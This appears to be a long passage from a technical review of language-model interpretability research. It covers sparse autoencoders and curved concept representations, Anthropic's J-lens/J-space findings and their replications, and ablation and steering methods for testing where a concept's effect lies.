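The curve then helps attention heads compare the character count with the line width. An attention head scores a match using a kind of dot product. If both numbers lay along a line, a count of 40 would score higher with a width of 80 than with a width of 40, because 40 × 80 is larger than 40 × 40. On a circle, the dot product is highest when the two angles match. The heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so they respond when a certain number of characters remains.

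Giving each count its own dimension would also allow this comparison, but it would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve is a good compromise because it uses few dimensions and still keeps different counts apart. They accept that the ten latents are an equally valid description of the same thing, but object that the latents break a simple operation into many small interactions, which they call a complexity tax.

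### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked what it would take for an SAE to represent such a shape well. They treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each concept present, where each concept has its own low-dimensional shape. If every shape is a ray from the origin, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. They distinguish three outcomes:

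- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole shape. The group has at most k latents, where k is the dimension of the subspace that contains the shape. For a circle k is 2, even though a single angle gives the position on it.
- **Shattering:** separate latents cover separate pieces of the shape, and they rarely fire together.
- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping pieces fire in changing combinations, and no group of k latents accounts for the shape.

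Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from certain conditions. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions in the dictionary. If k of the latents span exactly the subspace that contains the shape, if the SAE reconstructs every point on the shape with an error of at most λ, and if

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1} ,$$

then those k latents reconstruct the shape by themselves with an error proportional to λ. The guarantee applies when an idealised search procedure, instead of the trained encoder, chooses the latents.

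Real dictionaries are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. For a circle, μ has to be below 1/3, so a single pair of near-duplicate latents anywhere in the dictionary breaks the condition. Even the three latents at 120° break it, since their cosines are −0.5. For a six-dimensional shape, such as the character count, the limit is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is below the highest cosine expected by chance among 16,384 random directions in Gemma-2-2B. The proof also relies on signed coordinates, which an SAE doesn't have.

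To see what SAEs do in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial data in 128 dimensions. They used 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and line segments, and placed each in a random subspace. Each of the two million training inputs was the sum of points from four shapes, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each shape, they picked the few latents whose directions explained the most variance and measured how well those latents alone reconstructed the shape.

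Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated groups of latents shared the shapes between them, and with more, the SAEs moved into dilution. Even the best score doesn't mean complete capture, because four shapes have about ten coordinates in total on average, and four latents can't describe them all exactly. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the 48 shapes need only 126 dimensions in total and a model could have stored them in 128 without any overlap. A language model presumably has far more concepts than it could store that way.

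### The same test in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and they analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The test concepts included temperatures (150 sentences), days (420), years (199) and colours (about 900).

None of this produced compact capture. As they added latents to a concept's group, the reconstruction kept improving until the group had many more latents than the concept had dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime, where they say a concept's latents often outnumber its dimensions by about ten to one.

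The individual latents still followed patterns. Several SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that tracked the decade. For the days of the week, latents tended to specialise in particular days. Bhalla and colleagues also compared different SAEs and found that individual latents matched poorly between them, but the positions the SAEs gave to points on the same shape agreed strongly. This is consistent with the finding that subspaces recur across seeds.

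The result is an average over all nine concepts, which makes it harder to tell how much of the spread comes from the model and how much from the SAE. Four of the concepts, including temperature and age, are listed as lines. If any of those lines is straight, one latent and a bias would be enough to represent it, and the extra latents would come from the SAE. The days, years and colours need several dimensions, but dilution uses more latents than those dimensions require, so the model can account for some of the spread and the SAE adds the rest.

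### Finding a group of latents from how they fire

If a concept's latents form a group, researchers need a way to find it without labels. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by decoder cosine, but this can miss latents that belong together, because those that span a shape can be perpendicular and those that cover distant parts of it may point in different directions. Raw counts of how often latents fire together can also mislead, because a latent that fires on most tokens will fire alongside almost every other latent.

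Bhalla and colleagues use a model from physics, the Ising model, to correct for this. They record only whether each latent fires, with $s_i = 1$ if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and fit

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\,J_{ij}\,s_j .$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link between two latents that remains once the other latents are taken into account. If two latents fired together only because both tend to follow a third, their coupling would be zero, even though raw co-occurrence counts would link them.

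Capture gives positive couplings within a group, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. The method therefore groups latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring sign, then checks that each group's activations vary along only a few dimensions. In a small comparison using three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the concepts well, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires given another, but decoder cosines did not. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

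Negative couplings don't establish that a concept has several dimensions. The ten French latents would look shattered because they never fire together, even though they all write along one line. To tell whether a concept has several dimensions, a researcher would also have to measure how many dimensions the group's combined output covers. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround until someone develops an SAE that treats whole shapes as its basic units.

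### Triangles of belief

Uncertainty can also require several dimensions. If a text could be in any of three hidden states, a reader's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. The possible beliefs form a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences with hidden states develop such shapes in the residual stream.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for these geometries in Gemma-2-9B. Levinson sorted the decoder directions of 16,384 latents at layer 20 into groups that each lie near a low-dimensional subspace, then fitted a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent to each group's output. Thirteen groups, with 4 to 26 latents each, looked promising. On a small transformer trained on five known hidden processes, a similar procedure recovered all five, with an average R²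 of 0.61.

A group of latents can cover a triangle without the model representing a belief, for example if each latent detects a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the triangle predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. As a control, he put latents into random groups of the same sizes, and three of these passed the initial screening. Five of the 13 real groups passed the prediction test near the corners, in the interior or both. None of the three random groups passed it in either region.

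That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all three random ones would still fail about 29% of the time. A position in a triangle also combines information from several latents, so it could predict better than the best single latent without representing a belief. A fairer comparison would use predictions from two or three latents together.

Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards particular corners and checked whether the text changed to match. The best group, which seems to track grammatical person, scored 0.419, but random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. The grammatical-person group was the only one that did well on both tests, and its prediction advantage held only near the corners. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and there is no labelled data yet for checking how the model represents properties like grammatical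 person in ordinary text.

### The case for one-dimensional features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the simpler view that each feature has a single direction. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K such features, each with a non-negative strength. They prove that this description is essentially unique if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. No other dictionary that fits the activations exactly can use fewer active features per input, and one with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

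The theory predicts that larger dictionaries should keep the most common features of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. The match rate was 26% to 59% between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text. Some general latents disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further, as the theory predicts if splitting is temporary.

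Space isn't a problem for this view either, since by Garg and colleagues' bound, 150 nearly perpendicular directions for character counts would fit easily.

These results are good evidence that many latents are stable, but they don't count against curved representations, because a latent that covers one segment of a curve can also be stable. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found the same family of counting latents in dictionaries of different sizes. A true circle does conflict with Peng and colleagues' theory, which requires any small set of features to have linearly independent directions, because a circle lies in a plane and any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

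For weekdays, the evidence now favours the one-dimensional view. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's representation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

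Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at layer 2 and observed the effect on later layers. The effect changed little near each day and rapidly between days. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly stayed near the direction of one of them and moved closer to the centre, rather than falling between the two, as it would on a continuous circle. A one-dimensional feature should behave this way, because its direction is fixed and only its strength varies. On this account, the weekday circle consists of seven such features with overlapping directions.

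However, weekdays are an easy case for the one-dimensional view because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Part of the step pattern also came from the model's scores for the weekday names, but some of it remained without those scores.

### A test that would separate the views

The same experiment would be much more informative on a concept with real intermediate values, such as character count. A researcher could fit the curve without any lines of 46 to 54 characters, then check whether ordinary text with those counts falls on the predicted stretch. They could then move the activation along that stretch in an early layer and see whether the line break shifts by the right number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues tried a similar intervention, but they inserted averages for counts they had already recorded.

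If the line break shifts smoothly, the model is using the position on the curve, and the latents are segments of that curve. If it shifts in steps, with a flat stretch around the centre of each latent, the latents are more like separate features. The intervention must be early, because Gupta and colleagues found that even the weekday circle gives smooth changes when the intervention is close to the output.

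A second test would activate two distant latents together, such as the ones for about 20 and 120 characters. If they are separate features, each should keep its own effect, whereas no point on a single curve represents both counts. The test has to keep all six dimensions of the curve. On a flat circle of weekdays, equal amounts of Monday and Wednesday add up to the direction for Tuesday, so the result would look the same whether the days were separate features or points on one circle.

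## What interventions show about where a concept's effect lies

A direction can account for most of the variation in a model's activations and have almost no effect on its output. Suppose an activation has a component of 10 along direction a and a component of 1 along a perpendicular direction b, and later layers use only the component along b. The component along a accounts for 100 of the 101 units of the activation's squared length, but removing it does not change the model's output.

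SAEs are normally trained on squared error, so they favour high-variance directions, even ones that barely affect the model's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE that spent 593 latents on a direction with almost no effect on the model's behaviour. Counting latents would have made that direction seem like one of the most important in the model. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about written descriptions. People may be able to describe a feature well even if the network never uses it, so an intervention is needed to show that the network does.

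### Removing, adding and swapping

Ablation removes part of a model's activations and measures the effect on the model. Ablating a latent subtracts only that latent's contribution, while ablating a direction subtracts the activation's whole component along it. With the ten French latents, ablating the one for recipes affects only French recipes, but ablating the direction they share affects all French text.

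Steering adds a multiple of a concept's direction to an activation, whether or not the concept is present. Swapping exchanges the amounts of two concepts, so an activation with a lot of "spider" and little "ant" ends up with little "spider" and a lot of "ant".

If steering along a direction produces an effect, the direction is enough to produce it, though the model may normally do so another way. If ablating the direction changes nothing, the model may not use that direction, or it may have another copy of the concept.

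### Directions defined by what the model says

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers picked out directions by their effect on the output, not by variance. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how fast the final-layer vector changes in response to a small change in the residual stream, at the same token position t and at later positions t′. They averaged these rates of change over positions and 1,000 prompts:

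$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

This matrix is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns final-layer vectors into scores for each token gives one vector per token in the vocabulary. The "spider" vector, for example, is the direction in which a small push most raises the average score of "spider", at that point in the text or later. Averaging over prompts keeps the effects a direction has in general and mostly cancels those it has in only one context.

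There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so the J-lens vectors together may span all of it, but only about 25 are meaningfully active at once. J-space is therefore defined as the set of points a model can reach by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

The "workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a small selection of information to many separate processes. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two of the theory's developers point out that it predicts dedicated neurons in the brain, whereas J-space is a set of directions across the same units that carry everything else.

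### A small part of the variance with most of the effect

To test J-space, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Swapping the soccer vector for the rugby vector made the model answer "Rugby".

This doesn't show that J-space is special, because another direction for soccer might work as well. The researchers therefore built a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Then they split each vector into a J-space part, which 16 J-lens vectors could reconstruct, and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6–7% of the variance.

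A similar test used questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On these questions, the J-space part typically held 10–15% of the variance. The table gives the share of trials in which the swap succeeded, meaning that the intended answer ranked in the top five for naming or first for the two-step questions.

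| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows a test of whether later layers rebuild the concept. Swapping the concept in the remainder could cause later layers to write the new concept into J-space, which would then change the answer. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, most of the remainder's effect disappeared, so even the 28% came mainly through J-space.

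The naming results are less surprising than they look, because the J-lens finds directions that make the model say particular words, so swapping them should change what it says. The researchers also scaled every change in that test to the same length. At 6.5% of the variance, the J-space part is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the 59% and 5% compare the effects of equally large changes, not what each part contributes at its normal strength. The two-step results are stronger evidence, because the model never says "spider".

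The vector for the middle step, "spider", might contain some of the direction for the answer, "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. In that case, swapping "spider" and swapping "8" should work at the same depth. Swapping "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that the model computes "spider" before "8".

The effect in these results lies in a small part of the concept's representation. That part may span more than one direction, because it combines up to 16 vectors in the naming test and up to 25 in the two-step questions. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After eight animals, it showed animals in general, including ones not yet listed. The researchers conclude that the model represents a category through the vectors of many of its members. Dehaene and colleagues likewise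 suspect that several of the 25 or so active vectors may describe different aspects of one thing. Counting J-lens vectors can therefore overstate the number of separate concepts, as counting latents can.

### One vector, several later computations

If later computations share an upstream feature for a concept, a single change to that concept should affect all of them. Anthropic's researchers tested this by swapping the concept "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap led the model to give China's capital, language and continent.

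They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector. The model may store those concepts along directions that don't match a single token, or it may not use J-space for them at all.

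The successful interventions are among the best evidence for shared upstream features, because when one representation was changed, several computations changed accordingly. But the interventions worked only about half the time, even at double strength, so they don't show that every concept works this way.

The same model can also use a concept without going through J-space. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

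Line length gave a similar result. When the model had to report the length of a line, number words appeared in J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to continue the text, number words were essentially absent and the same swap didn't move the line break. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, moving the activation along the curve for character count did change where the line broke. So models seem to hold the count in at least two forms, one for line breaks and another for answering questions, and a direction that controls one use of a concept may have no effect on another.

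### How SAE latents relate to J-space

Only a small fraction of SAE latents had decoder directions aligned with J-space. Most of the others represented syntax and low-level bookkeeping. Most of an SAE's dictionary may therefore describe information that the model uses in routine processing, or hardly uses, but doesn't make available for general use.

The latents that aligned with J-space had unusually large effects on later layers. In the middle of the model, the next MLP layer responded about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. Among latents, the response was strongest for the 1% most aligned with J-space, while the least aligned half had roughly the same effect as random directions. In some layers, the top 1% had a stronger effect than the J-lens vectors. The researchers think this suggests that these latents sometimes capture the directions the model uses better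 than the lens does, because a latent doesn't have to correspond to one token.

### Attempts to replicate the lens

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B for *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory that many computations read from, but he regards J-space as an approximation of it. He expects the lens to miss concepts that can't be named with a single token. He also expects its errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing a slightly wrong vector removes only part of the concept.

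In *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and Nanda changed how the lens calculates effects. Their version gave clearer results in early layers and detected relevant concepts that the J-lens missed, so some of what the original tests counted as remainder may also belong to the working memory.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens was worse at identifying the right answer than the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's output matrix directly to earlier layers. This was true in all 11 layers tested, and fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help. The replication tested reading, not swapping, and GPT-2 is far smaller than the models Anthropic studied. The result is a reason to doubt that the lens works in small models, but it is only weak evidence about swaps in large ones. Anthropic's researchers say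 they don't know how J-space depends on model size.

### What one latent does to the output

A latent writes along the same direction every time it fires, but later layers can turn that direction into different changes in the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much these changes vary, using three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Then they compared only the directions of these changes.

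Most of the latents studied came from a search for ones that control which country the model associates with a city. The table covers those active in at least eight contexts.

| Pattern of effects on the output | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Two opposite directions, or several distinct ones | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Mostly within a small subspace | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
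| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No pattern met the criteria | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

The small-subspace row includes latents with a steady average effect plus some variation within a few dimensions. Latents with one consistent effect were rare in every dictionary. The overall proportions are less certain because the bottom row is large, and different criteria would probably move some of its latents to other rows.

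Hoang and colleagues also looked at latents that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. They made 239 selections across four tasks and three dictionaries, choosing some latents for more than one task. Only three had one consistent effect and three stayed within a small subspace, while 74 were diffuse and 159 fitted no pattern. This makes sense because a latent that helps with copying should raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

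If the model has a single direction for France, removing it should make "Paris" less likely after a question about the capital and "French" less likely after a question about the language. Anthropic's France swap had this kind of varied effect, even though it changed the same vectors every time. So varied effects on the output don't show that a concept is spread across the residual stream. But because of them, a latent with a clear meaning may not be a reliable way to change the output consistently.

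### Why the same push works in some contexts and not in others

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (October 2026) offers a more general account of when a push along a direction works. Let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token, and let p be the model's current probabilities. For a small push v, the change in the concept's total probability is approximately

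$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\operatorname{Corr}_p(r,\,Jv) .$$

Here J converts a change in the activation into a change in the output scores in one context. The standard deviation σ and the correlation are taken over all tokens, weighted by p.

The first term, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. This explains how activations can vary a lot along a direction that has little effect on the output. The sensitive directions also depend on the context, so a direction may affect the output in one sentence but not in another.

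Responsiveness, the second term, depends on how plausible the concept already is. If its tokens have a total probability of q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 when q is 50% and 0.01 when q is 0.01%, so the same push has about one-fiftieth of the effect on the less likely concept. When the researchers steered models without making the text much less fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely.

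The third term, alignment, is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens and negative if it favours others. The researchers tested mean-difference directions, which they computed as in Henry's study, by comparing average activations with and without the concept. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low, and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low, than when all three terms were high. When alignment was low, the direction could even suppress its own concept.

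The effect of a push also depends on its position in the text. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the output is most sensitive to changes at the last position. But a push towards "green" should have 3.2 times as much effect at the earlier word "green" as at the last position, because the push's alignment is 0.88 at the earlier word and 0.14 at the last position.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the concept may lie along another direction, or the direction may be right but have little effect in that context. Testing the intervention in many contexts, including ones where the concept is already fairly plausible, would help distinguish these explanations.

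### Steering with one latent or with an average

If a concept is spread over several latents, a mean-difference direction should steer better than any single latent. In the earlier punctuation example, each latent had a cosine of 0.71 with the shared punctuation vector. An average over texts in which ten such latents fire equally often has a cosine of 0.95 with that vector, because the parts unique to each latent mostly average out.

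Wu and colleagues compared steering methods in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. According to Hoang and colleagues' summary, SAE latents were unreliable and often did worse than simpler baselines. This fits the idea that concepts are spread out, but it could also be because researchers chose the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs are good for steering*, separate latents that mainly detect patterns in the input from latents that have a recognisable effect on the output. Researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the text on which it fires, so they may choose one that detects the concept when another would steer better. The AxBench result therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from spread and how much from the choice of latent.

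A probe trained with labels can have the same problem, even though it isn't limited to one latent. In the study of causal effectiveness, mean-difference directions had 26% more capacity than the directions found by linear probes, and 90% more than random ones. New probes that could use only the 128 dimensions to which the output was most sensitive improved steering by between 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, and often matched mean-difference steering. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

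Nearly all the information needed to detect a concept was in a small set of directions that affect the output. An ordinary probe also uses directions that help it detect the concept but have little effect on the output. The study didn't test SAE latents, but SAEs also learn without regard to what later layers use, so their latents could include such directions too.

### Backup copies and distributed codes

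When removing a latent has no effect, the model may have a backup for it, or the latent may be one small part of a code that many units share. Removing one unit at a time can't distinguish these two explanations.

Suppose a later computation needs a total of 1 along some direction, and anything above 1 makes no difference. In one model, three units each write 1, so any one of them is enough. In another, 100 units each write 0.01. Removing one unit leaves the effect unchanged in the first model and reduces it by 1% in the second, a difference that would be too small to detect in a noisy experiment. Removing all the units eliminates the effect in both models.

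Removing part of the group is more informative. Removing two of the three backups leaves the effect intact, but removing two thirds of the 100 units leaves only about a third of it. Researchers can also remove the whole group and then restore one unit. Restoring a backup brings back the full effect, while restoring one of the 100 units brings back only 1% of it.

That still doesn't show how many directions the concept occupies, since all 100 units write along the same one. Low-rank reconstruction, the method used earlier on the transformer with readable units, tests this by confining the group's combined output to a few dimensions. If one dimension restores the behaviour, the concept uses many units but only one direction. The table adds a third model, in which ten units write along perpendicular directions and later layers use all ten values separately.

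| Arrangement | Remove one unit | Remove all, restore one | Replace the output with a one-dimensional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three backups on one direction | No loss | Full effect | Full effect |
| 100 units sharing one direction | 1% loss | 1% of the effect | Full effect |
| Ten units on ten directions | One value lost | One value restored | At most a small part restored |

The reconstruction has to preserve the model's behaviour. If it preserved variance instead, it would keep direction a from the start of this section and discard b, the only one of the two that affects that behaviour.

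Group removal also needs a control, because removing many latents at once could disrupt the model regardless of what they represent. Hoang and colleagues compared each group with 20 other groups of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their latents fire. In a task where certain words in the prompt determine a label, removing nine TopK latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing a matched group left it at 93.6% on average. The nine latents clearly matter as a group, but because they were all removed together, the result doesn't show whether some are backups for others. Testing every non-empty subset of the nine would take only 511 ablations.

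*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* also reports that, in the transformer with readable units, concepts tied to particular tokens tended to have one unit each, while abstract concepts used many, especially in deeper layers. One concept involved 562 units. When training also penalised units for firing together, that concept ended up in a single unit that the researchers could edit, and the model predicted just as well. At least in this unusual architecture, the number of units a concept uses depends partly on the training objective.
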